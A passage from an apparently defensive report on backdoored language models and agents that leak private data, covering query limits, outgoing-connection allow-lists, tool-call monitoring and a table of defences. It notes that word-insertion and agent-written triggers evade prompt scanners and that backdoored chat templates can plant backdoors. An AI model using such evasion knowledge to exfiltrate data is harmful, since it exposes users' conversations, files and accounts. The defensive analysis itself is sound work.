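Query limits can slow extraction. Zhang, Sun and colleagues collected 100,000 replies to recover private prompts from a backdoored model. At 1,000 queries a day, this would take one account 100 days, though an attacker could open several accounts. Returning only text, without token probabilities, would block attacks that need those probabilities but not attacks that use the text of the replies. Training only on answers also reduced extraction in Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, and it has little downside if the company doesn't need the model to predict questions.

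#### Outgoing connections

A list of approved destinations stops an agent from contacting an attacker's server if the list covers domain name lookups and excludes sites that accept uploads from strangers. It also blocks useful sites until someone approves them, so it suits an agent that checks a few couriers' websites better than one that searches the whole web.

#### Monitoring tool calls

Looking for triggers in users' messages is unlikely to work. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested prompt scanners on models that handle both text and images, using 100 messages for each kind of trigger. The best scanner, which looks for gibberish, caught 70% of triggers that used lookalike characters but only 4% to 6% of those that inserted words. Scanners designed to detect prompt injection caught almost none of either kind. Zhang and Pei also cite an attack that uses language-model agents to write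 natural-sounding triggers that GPT-based detectors miss.

The action that a trigger causes is easier to check. The *SilentCall* monitor caught every theft in its test, though it added a short delay and raised a few false alarms. But the thefts were all of one kind, and the general guard models that Boisvert and colleagues tested stopped very few attacks. Monitoring is therefore most useful alongside fixed limits. If an agent can reach only three approved sites and one customer's order, an attack that the monitor misses exposes much less.

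NCSC-NZ recommends comparing a model's inputs and outputs with its normal behaviour, which could reveal unexpected personal details in replies. The company has to be sure that its record of normal behaviour is clean, because thefts would look normal if the backdoor was already active when the company made that record.

The table matches the defences to the three stores of sensitive information.

| Defence | Original training data | A company's fine-tuning data | Users' conversations, files and accounts |
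|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out or masking sensitive details | Prevents memorisation of the details removed | Prevents memorisation of the details removed | Helps only where the task doesn't need them |
| Origin records and hashes | Reveal later changes, but not poison present from the start | Reveal swapped files, but not bad contributions | No direct protection |
| Removing duplicates | Reduces memorisation | Reduces memorisation and strengthens differential privacy | No direct protection |
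| Filtering for poison | Catches obvious cases | Catches obvious cases | May remove some poison that would plant a backdoor |
| Differential privacy | Limits leaks only if the developer used it in pretraining | Limits what one record reveals, if ε is small and the code is honest | No protection |
| Backdoor scanning | Little protection, since extraction often needs no trigger | May find some altered base models | May find fixed triggers; untested on data theft |
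| Safe formats and signatures | No protection against memorisation | Block some malicious code and swapped base models | Block some malware and swapped models |
| Checking the chat template | No protection | No protection against memorisation | Removes backdoors that someone added to the template |
| Restricting queries | Slows extraction | Slows extraction and keeps out unauthorised users | Little protection if the agent sends data out itself |
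| Restricting an agent's access to data | No protection against memorisation | No protection against memorisation | Reduces what can leak |
| Restricting outgoing connections | No protection if the attacker can query the model | No protection if the attacker can query the model | Blocks unapproved destinations |
| Monitoring tool calls | No protection if the attacker reads ordinary replies | No protection if the attacker reads ordinary replies | Can stop thefts, with some false alarms and delay |
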